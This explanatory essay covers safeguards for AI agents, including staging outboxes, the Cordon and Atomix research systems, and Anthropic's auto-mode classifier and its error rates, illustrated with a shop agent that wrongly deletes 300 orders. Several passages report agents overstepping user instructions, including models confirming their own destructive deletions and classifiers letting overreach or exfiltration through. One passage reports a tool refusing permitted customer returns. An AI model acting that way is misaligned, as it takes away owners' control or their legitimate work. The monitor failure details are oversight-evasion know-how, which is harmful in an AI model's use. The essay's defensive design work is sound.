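Regulators haven't settled whether an agent's wrong purchase is unauthorized. Chargeflow, which sells dispute software, writes that no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK determines this. That seems too strong for American bank disputes, given the CFPB's comments, but fair for claims against agent companies. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026).

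There is a good case for making the provider pay for an agent's mistakes, because the provider can improve the agent and spread the cost over many users. This works best where the agent broke a recorded instruction. If providers also had to pay when an agent went against a wish the buyer never expressed, buyers would have less reason to write careful instructions, and some would blame the agent for purchases they regretted.

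### The seller's side of a reversal

The shop also sells lamps, and some of its customers will send agents to buy them. Suppose a lamp sells for 100 euros and costs the shop 75 euros to buy and ship, so a normal sale earns 25 euros. If a customer wins a chargeback and keeps the lamp, the shop loses the 75 euros and perhaps a 15-euro fee. It then needs the profit from nearly four normal sales to recover the loss.

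Some of those claims will be dishonest. A customer who wanted the lamp can say that the agent ordered it by mistake, and the shop can't see what the customer told the agent. But Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026), in *2026: The Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree*, a talk for a merchants' association, say the real challenge is honest mistakes, confused cardholders and buyer's remorse.

Goodwin expects consumers who regret a purchase to claim there was a delivery problem, and expects the seller to bear the loss in practice. Sellers with many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing the ability to take cards. Large sellers can shift some of the risk to agent companies by contract, but a small shop probably can't. It can still show its return terms before the agent pays and keep any signed mandate as evidence.

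The Consumer Bankers Association has warned that widespread agent mistakes could overwhelm the system for handling disputes, according to Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk*. The company relaying this warning sells chargeback services, and none of these sources gives a measured rate of disputes over agent purchases.

### Stablecoins and final payment

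Some payment systems for agents avoid chargebacks altogether. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. Agents can pay with stablecoins through x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in 2025. It is named after a web status code that means "payment required":

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a data file.
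2. The server replies with code 402, a price and a payment address.
3. The agent's wallet, the software that holds its tokens, signs a transfer for that price.
4. The agent repeats the request with the signed transfer attached.
5. The server, or a service working for it, checks the transfer and submits it to the blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions. The server then delivers the file.

A stablecoin payment can settle in seconds, and there is no bank between the buyer and seller that can reverse it. Only the seller can make a refund, by sending a new payment. Issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze tokens, typically in response to crime or sanctions, but this doesn't give an unhappy buyer a right to a refund. A buyer can still sue if they can identify the seller and the sum is large enough to justify it.

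This removes sellers' risk that a customer keeps the product and takes back the money. It also makes one-cent purchases practical, because a card's fixed fee would take the whole payment. Buyers take on the risk of fraud and non-delivery instead.

The owner then has to rely almost entirely on limits set before payment. An agent stuck in a loop that makes 100 one-cent purchases a minute spends $1,440 a day, and a cap of 50 cents per payment would never stop it. If the owner puts only $50 in the wallet and doesn't let it refill automatically, the loop ends after 50 minutes, though the $50 is almost certainly lost.

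## Can effects on the outside world be held back until the work is checked?

The shop's emails are hard to correct because nobody can unsend them, but an email does no harm until it is sent. Staging therefore keeps the agent's messages and requests in an outbox while the agent works on a private copy of the files and records. Once the whole task has been checked, everything is either released or discarded.

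In the shop, the agent would run its faulty migration on a copy of the database, and its 300 emails promising refunds would wait in the outbox. The check would show that the copy has 300 fewer orders than the original. The harness would then delete both the copy and the emails, so no customer would receive one.

The idea predates AI agents. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, called an action "real" if nobody can undo it, such as dispensing cash. He concluded that a system must defer real actions until the transaction commits, or becomes final. Until then, the system only records what it intends to do. Each recorded action has a number, so a crash while the system is carrying out the actions doesn't make a cash machine pay out twice.

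### Drafts, dry runs and "undo send"

Several familiar features also delay an action or preview it. They differ most in what happens if nobody looks:

| Method | What happens to the 300 emails | If nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent saves them in the mail account for a person to send | They stay unsent |
| Dry run | The mail tool lists what it would send | Nothing goes out unless the agent starts the real run |
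| "Undo send" | The mail program waits briefly, then sends them | They all go out |
| Outbox with a check | The harness holds them until the whole task passes | They stay unsent, unless an automatic check passes them |

"Undo send" holds an email for 30 seconds, which helps a person who spots a typo just after clicking but not an owner who is asleep while the agent works. Saving the emails as drafts is safer and needs no new software, but the owner has to judge 300 emails without seeing the migration that produced them.

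A dry run only predicts what the real run will do, and the prediction may be wrong if the data changes in between. The agent can also often switch the dry run off. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, studied tools from 1,000 code repositories in the official registry of MCP servers. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Another 9% have one that the model can satisfy itself, for example by setting "dry run" to false.

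Models readily confirm their own actions. In one test, a tool deleted a note only if the request included a confirmation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash included it on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the tool had asked for it and without asking the user. Previewing an action is therefore a safeguard only if something other than the model controls whether the action is carried out.

### Holding the email but making the booking

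*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to whether it can be reversed. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email but reports it to the agent as queued, so the agent can carry on. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

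They tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labeled as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything. Two older transaction methods also let no invalid emails out, but they needed more code for each tool. The last row shows how much the results depend on the labels, and people disagree about labels, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they rated tools for reversibility.

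Atomix controls when an email is sent, but it doesn't check whether the content is correct. If neither the shop's migration nor any of the 300 emails produces a technical error, Atomix releases the emails. Developers who want the content checked just before release have to write that check themselves.

### When every step looks acceptable

Checking each call separately would not have caught the shop's mistake either, because each email goes to a real customer and promises only one refund. But if every deleted order was for a 100-euro lamp, the emails together promise 30,000 euros in refunds to customers who wanted their lamps.

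Actions that are each acceptable alone can break a rule when combined. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that makes two bookings. Both succeed, but together they exceed the budget. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a model that looks up a list of patients and a medication database. The rules allow each lookup, but the model can combine the results into information it should not reveal.

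A check of the whole run can catch some unsafe runs that call-by-call approval misses. *SciTrace* (2026) examined runs of a scientific research agent in which a monitor had approved every call but GPT-4o rated the whole run unsafe. A check that followed the sequence of calls caught 78.8% of these runs. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on GPT-4o's ratings.

### How Cordon decides what to release

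*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the whole task with staging. In its main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an access key, summarizes them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each step is normal for this job, but the message may contain information derived from the key.

Cordon intercepts each tool call after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. It then keeps four things:

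- **Shadow state.** File changes go to a private copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
- **An effect outbox.** Each waiting message or request has a destination, its contents, its approval status and a key that prevents a second sending.
- **Lineage.** Cordon records which results fed which later results and effects. In the example, the record leads from the logs to the summary to the Slack message. It still marks the message as derived from a secret if the summary has reworded everything.
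- **A recovery log.** This records what Cordon has committed, discarded or sent, so that it can continue safely after a crash.

At the end, Cordon applies a commit rule:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the task, E its external effects, and W and D its local writes and deletions. Cₜ stands for what the user wants, what the agent may do and what the system's policy allows at time t. The task may commit only if all three conditions on the right hold: it is valid under Cₜ, its external effects are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the local files. The second condition matters because checking an email can't stop it once it has been sent.

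If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes into the real files and releases the approved effects. If it fails, Cordon discards both. A task can also wait for a person's approval, which covers only one action, one destination and a limited time.

Cordon's prototype stages files, so the shop would need a similar staged copy of its database. A rule against mass deletion could then stop the migration, because Cordon counts the deletions waiting in a task and compares the total with a limit. The lineage record would also connect all 300 emails to the same list of supposed duplicates. But if the faulty script had deleted only eight orders, it might have stayed under the limit, and the lineage record would not show that the script's definition of a duplicate is wrong.

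### The result of 45 out of 45

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 multi-step tasks that risked changing sensitive files, leaking secrets or causing mass deletions. An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Defenses adapted from existing approaches, such as sandboxes, tool permissions and output filters, stopped 14 before commit, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit.

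The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same researchers designed Cordon, adapted the competing defenses and wrote the tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules cover. They also crossed nine kinds of defense with five kinds of risk, so each kind faced only five tasks. Products usually combine several defenses, and the score of 14 doesn't show how well a combination would perform.

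All 45 tasks were risky, so a system that blocked everything would also have scored 45. The researchers therefore ran Cordon on subsets of two ordinary benchmarks. The success rate was 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one benchmark, and 100% with and without it on the other. This suggests Cordon doesn't prevent much normal work, although success rates don't measure how often a person would have to approve something.

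In 15 trials of cleaning up after failed work, Cordon removed every leftover change, and the next step worked each time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the next step failed in all 15 trials.

### YoloFS and the files an agent changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for a narrower purpose. It stages changes to files anywhere on the computer, including those that Git ignores, and only the user can commit them. Inside the project, commands run without an approval prompt because their changes aren't final. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot, and YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in case going back was a mistake.

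This let the agent undo the hidden damage in eight of the 11 small test projects, although the researchers had not told it to look for any. In one project, a program meant to check code deleted two files. The agent judged this odd for such a tool and went back to an earlier state.

In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original.
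- An installation script replaced the settings and the password file with default versions.
- A repair program reset two settings files.

All three could pass for a normal part of the job. The changes were still staged, so the user could reject them, but the experiment didn't test whether a user would. Each project had at most 41 lines of code, and a reset password file is much easier to spot there than among thousands of changed files.

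Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| Setup | Success | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's interruptions by more than half, but Codex's sandbox did equally well. The count includes only interruptions that the user had to answer before the agent could continue, so it excludes the user's final review. That review would add one decision per task if the user committed after each one, but a single review can also cover a long session.

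YoloFS handles reads differently, because an agent that has read a password can't be made to forget it. It uses a method called progressive permission. When a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the command and prompts the user, who can allow or deny access once or save the answer as a rule. The prompt names the file, such as the user's SSH key, so the user doesn't have to guess what an installation command will read. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.

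YoloFS covers only files. It would stage the shop's two code edits and catch damage from the package's install script, but the emails and the purchase would need an outbox.

### Steps that need a real reply

An outbox works well for the shop's emails because no later step depends on a customer's answer. But if the harness holds the subscription payment, it blocks a later step. The service issues an access key when the shop pays, and the agent needs that key to connect the service to the shop's code.

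Gray described this problem in 1981, using the example of a travel agent who arranges flights, a car and a hotel. He wrote that the transaction concept "crumbles under this example". Each booking is already final for the company that accepted it, and the travel agent needs that company's answer before making the next one. Gray proposed making the bookings for real and recording how to cancel each one. Atomix does much the same. Staging can therefore hold back the confirmation email at the end, but the earlier bookings still depend on compensation, which here means cancelling them.

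The agent could also continue with a made-up reply. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) proposes that an agent predict a slow tool's answer, work ahead from that prediction and keep the work if the real answer matches. This saves time but doesn't hold back effects on the outside world, because the real request still goes out immediately. *Speculative Actions* (2025) warns that working ahead on a guess is safe only where someone can reverse the results of a wrong guess.

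If the payment were held, the shop's agent could write the connecting code with a placeholder key. A wrong guess on a private copy would only waste work. But the agent couldn't test the connection, so the owner would have to approve the purchase without knowing whether the service works with the shop's payment processor, and would already have paid if it doesn't.

A trial mode would let the agent get realistic replies without real effects, but many services don't offer one. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports that live company tools often lack an isolated test environment and that using them risks unwanted changes to customer data. Its benchmark instead uses a language model to imitate the replies of 281 tools. That is enough for a benchmark, but a real service may reject a payment that the imitation accepted.

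### What can change while the work waits

Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues write in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that holding output delays its delivery and slows the system that holds it. In the shop, customers who really were charged twice would wait until morning to hear about their refunds.

The live shop also keeps changing while staged work waits for review. If the agent finishes at ten in the evening and the owner looks at eight the next morning, the shop has taken about 200 new orders, so the harness should rerun the migration on the current records. Some emails may also be wrong by then, for example because a customer complained overnight and has already received the refund.

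A cautious harness could refuse to release anything if the underlying record has changed. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that this also blocks harmless cases. If the customer has only corrected a phone number, the refund email is still right. They contrast this with checking the facts that matter, in this case whether the shop still owes the refund. That check blocks fewer good actions, but somebody has to list the relevant facts, and the check will miss any left off the list.

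An agent's permission can also end between the check and the action. If a check at ten in the evening shows that the agent may promise refunds, and the owner withdraws that right at midnight, the check is then out of date. The design in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) therefore treats an early check as provisional and repeats it at the moment of the action.

### Effects that get past the outbox

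An outbox holds only the calls that pass through it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that if a tool sends an email directly, discarding the task can't retract the email. Cordon therefore blocks tools it can't monitor, or at least records that they crossed the boundary.

A lookup can also affect the outside world. Suppose the agent checks whether a complaint is genuine by entering the customer's name and address in an outside fraud database. This changes nothing in the shop, so a harness might run the lookup immediately, but the database company would then have the customer's details. To prevent this, the harness would need to hold any lookup that sends private data, as it would a message, even though the agent probably needs the answer for its next step.

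Releasing the outbox can also fail partway. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no program running on top of the tools can guarantee that several irreversible actions either all happen or none do. If the mail server stops accepting messages after 120 of the 300 emails, the other 180 customers don't get the promise. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out. The owner still has to decide whether to send the rest.

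### The release is another decision

Cordon held the harmful effects in time in its 45 interceptions, but when the rules require a person's approval, that person can still let them go ahead. If people approved the held tasks as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands (86%), about 39 of the 45 would go ahead.

The real figure could well be lower, because the owner makes one decision about a finished task instead of fifty about its steps, and can take time over it. The presentation probably matters a lot. An owner shown a list of 300 polite emails might read two and release them all. A summary could show that the emails promise 30,000 euros in refunds, while the card company's records list only 12 double charges. The harness should take those numbers from the outbox and the payment records, since an agent relying on its own list of duplicates would report 300 double charges.

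## Which actions still need a decision beforehand, and who should make it?

The owner can still stop the 300 emails because the outbox holds them until someone decides whether to send them. But nobody can hold and review everything an agent does. For each kind of action, someone has to choose whether to check it beforehand, repair any damage afterwards, or take on the work of both.

### Blocking compared with undoing

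Suppose a check blocks a share *b* of the harm an agent would otherwise do, and people detect and undo a share *u* of the rest in time. The share that remains is

(1 − *b*)(1 − *u*)

A check alone leaves 1 − *b* of the harm and undo alone leaves 1 − *u*, so undo alone is better whenever *u* is greater than *b*. Adding a check to undo prevents a further *b*(1 − *u*) of the harm.

All the numbers in this table are illustrative. The check blocks half the harm (*b* = 0.5), and each row starts with 100 units of harm:

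| Mistake | *u* | Left with a check alone | Left with undo alone | Left with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad edit to a project file | 0.95 | 50 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Deleted database with a daily backup | 0.6 | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Leaked secret | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

If undo is already in place, adding the check prevents 2.5 units of harm from the edit and 50 from the leak, which is 20 times as much. For the database, *u* depends on the owner's preparations, and it falls to zero if the agent can delete the backup too.

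Whether a prompt is worthwhile also depends on the size of the possible loss. Suppose, again for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that answering a prompt costs the owner 10 cents of time. If a bad edit costs 100 euros, the prompt saves an average of a quarter of a cent per edit, which is less than it costs. If a lost database costs 10,000 euros, the prompt saves an average of 2 euros each time, or 20 times its cost.

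The formula assumes that the mistakes a check misses are as easy to undo as those it catches. They may be harder to undo, because a mistake that looks normal beforehand can also look normal afterwards.

### When more prompts mean less safety

For a human check, *b* also depends on how many other prompts the person has answered. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them risky or ambiguous. A model scored each action's risk and sent the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set capacity, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

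| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending reviewers every request was worse in every case, because harmless requests used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan did not test it on people. The safest shares of requests to send are also high because the scoring model judged these hard cases poorly by itself.

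People may disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, and it labeled 87 of them safe as a "pragmatic" reviewer but 45 as a "cautious" one. Which actions should require approval beforehand therefore depends partly on how much risk the owner accepts.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's auto mode makes a rough version of the block-or-undo comparison. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code handles most actions in this order:

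1. It applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule brings up a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project, where version control can reverse a mistake, with a few exceptions such as protected settings.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the action classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives only a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same evidence again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier's input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward allowing a bad action.

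Some blocks depend on what the user asked for. According to Anthropic, an instruction to force-push a particular branch authorizes a force push, which can erase the branch's history, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not. The classifier should never approve sending private data to an outside party, even if the user asks, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This fits the formula, since *u* is zero for a leak.

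The classifier blocks migrations of live databases by default. If the shop's owner only asked the agent to stop double charges, the classifier should block the migration until the owner specifically asks for it. The owner could also add an "ask" rule for the mail tool. This is safer than typing "don't email anyone yet", because the classifier can lose that instruction when the harness shortens a long session.

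When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
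| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% is about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed.

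In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat approval of one deletion as approval of the next. This error is hard to fix because the user may never have said how far their permission went.

Anthropic later gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% in tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which placed synthetic attacks in real coding sessions. The improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Neither figure is comparable with the 17%, because the tests used deliberate attacks, while most of the 52 real cases were probably well-meant overreach.

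The evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret because the sessions aren't a random sample. Serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%) in sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

The comparison could reverse if the monitoring flags one mode more often than the other. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the monitoring flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would then give 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each mode.

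Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to test prompt injection against three Claude models. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded when the models ran without permission checks, so most of the protection in this test came from the models.

### What other vendors review

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewing agent considers only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, so it doesn't review a command that deletes unsaved work inside the project. Claude Code checks for unsaved work before such a command and passes the result to the classifier.

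Cursor's classifier is more cautious when a mistake would be serious. It can open files before it decides, because a script's name may not show what the script does. Gomes and McPeak ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they took this as a sign that the written policy was unclear.

| Product | Harmful actions missed in the vendor's tests | Actions blocked in ordinary use |
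|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 17% of real overreach, 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Codex | 9.7% of synthetic overreach, 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Cursor | Not published | About 4% of reviewed actions |

Each company chose its own test cases, so these figures can't show which product is safest. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Codex's review does not guarantee security and should not be relied on to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

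When a Codex user overrules a denial, the permission covers only one retry of that exact action, so a careless approval doesn't carry over to later actions. The reviewing agent can still refuse the retry.

### Why reversibility isn't enough

The program POLAR blocks any action with a reversibility score below 0.8, even if the user wants it. In the simulated shop, the call it blocked most often was gpt-oss-120B's attempt to process a customer's return (150 times). Customers may well have asked for those returns.

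The score may not explain POLAR's better results with airline bookings. Kang and colleagues tested a version that accepted only exact reversals. None of the airline tools had one, so this version refused nearly every change. It still improved one model's average task score by 0.087, about as much as the full version's 0.080.

When an action can't be undone, an agent has good reason to ask before taking it, but little reason to refuse it outright. A sent email can't be recalled, for example, but customers who really were charged twice still need to receive one.

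### Showing people the consequences

An approval prompt has to show the person what they need to know to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The prompt looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

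They had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
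| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The consequence screen displayed one sentence explaining that the file contained raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals with this screen than with the log, but the range ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more, so the difference could be due to chance. The screens were always accurate, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong summary.

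The program that supplies these statements can also block actions. In a separate test with one agent, it reduced the share of attack runs that ended in an unsafe effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software should block clear violations and send people the cases where it lacks evidence, which would save their attention for those cases.

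### Approving a plan

A person can also approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan first and the pull request later.

A plan can still leave an important choice unstated. "Mark duplicate charges" doesn't say what counts as a duplicate, and that choice lost the shop 300 orders. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes that an agent look for such unresolved choices before it starts, and ask the user about any with serious consequences before doing work that depends on the answer. Asking what counted as a duplicate could have saved the orders. Auto mode, by contrast, encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

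*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates when an agent should pause during a task for the user to check its work. The model weighs the time a check takes against the time the user would lose if an error spread and the agent had to redo several steps. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

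The model places checks after steps because it assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step. That assumption doesn't hold for an email or a payment, so the check has to come before the step, however rarely the agent makes mistakes.

### Should a person decide at all?

One argument for having a person decide is that a person can be held accountable. If the shop promises 30,000 euros in refunds by mistake, a classifier can't answer to the customers or the bank. The law also requires human oversight of some systems, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft European standard on how to provide it. The counterargument is that a person who approves actions without reading them gets blamed for harm they did nothing to prevent. The owner can instead take responsibility for the rules the classifier applies.

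People also know things that never appear in the conversation. The owner may remember that a customer always orders two lamps, or may not want to spend the money. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were about consent, which the user knows best. But this knowledge helps only if the approval request reminds the owner of it, and a request that shows only a line of code probably won't.

The most serious objection to classifiers is that they may make the same errors as the agent, in part because both often come from the same company. By default, Claude Code uses Sonnet 5 as its classifier, but if Sonnet 5 isn't available, it can use the model that runs the agent. A model that misunderstands a task may also misjudge an action based on that misunderstanding. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models can favor outputs like their own. *The 2026 Singapore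 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that when AI oversees AI, people may struggle to verify the oversight.

People can share errors too, since a whole team may approve by habit. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers caught very few of the commands that the classifier missed. A classifier from another company might make different errors, and a fixed rule such as a spending cap doesn't depend on any model's judgment. These measures address shared errors better than a tired person does, but they can't supply information that only the owner has.

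Anthropic says that auto mode, which uses a classifier, is arguably a step backward for someone who actually reviews every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

For the shop, a reasonable division would be:

| Step | Who decides beforehand | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit two files | Nobody | Git can restore them, and the owner will see the diff |
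| Install a package | The classifier, with a sandbox as a second limit | The owner can't judge an install script from its name |
| Migrate the live database | The owner, after a rehearsal on a copy | A mistake is expensive, and the owner can compare the number of orders |
| Buy the subscription | The owner, with a spending cap | Only the owner knows whether it is worth the money |
| Send the emails | The owner, who sees the total refunds promised | Nobody can unsend them |
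| Send a password to an outsider | A fixed rule that always refuses | The task never requires it |

This leaves the owner with three decisions. People typically spent 33 seconds on the consequence screen, so three decisions would take less than two minutes, while a hundred prompts of the same quality would take 55 minutes.
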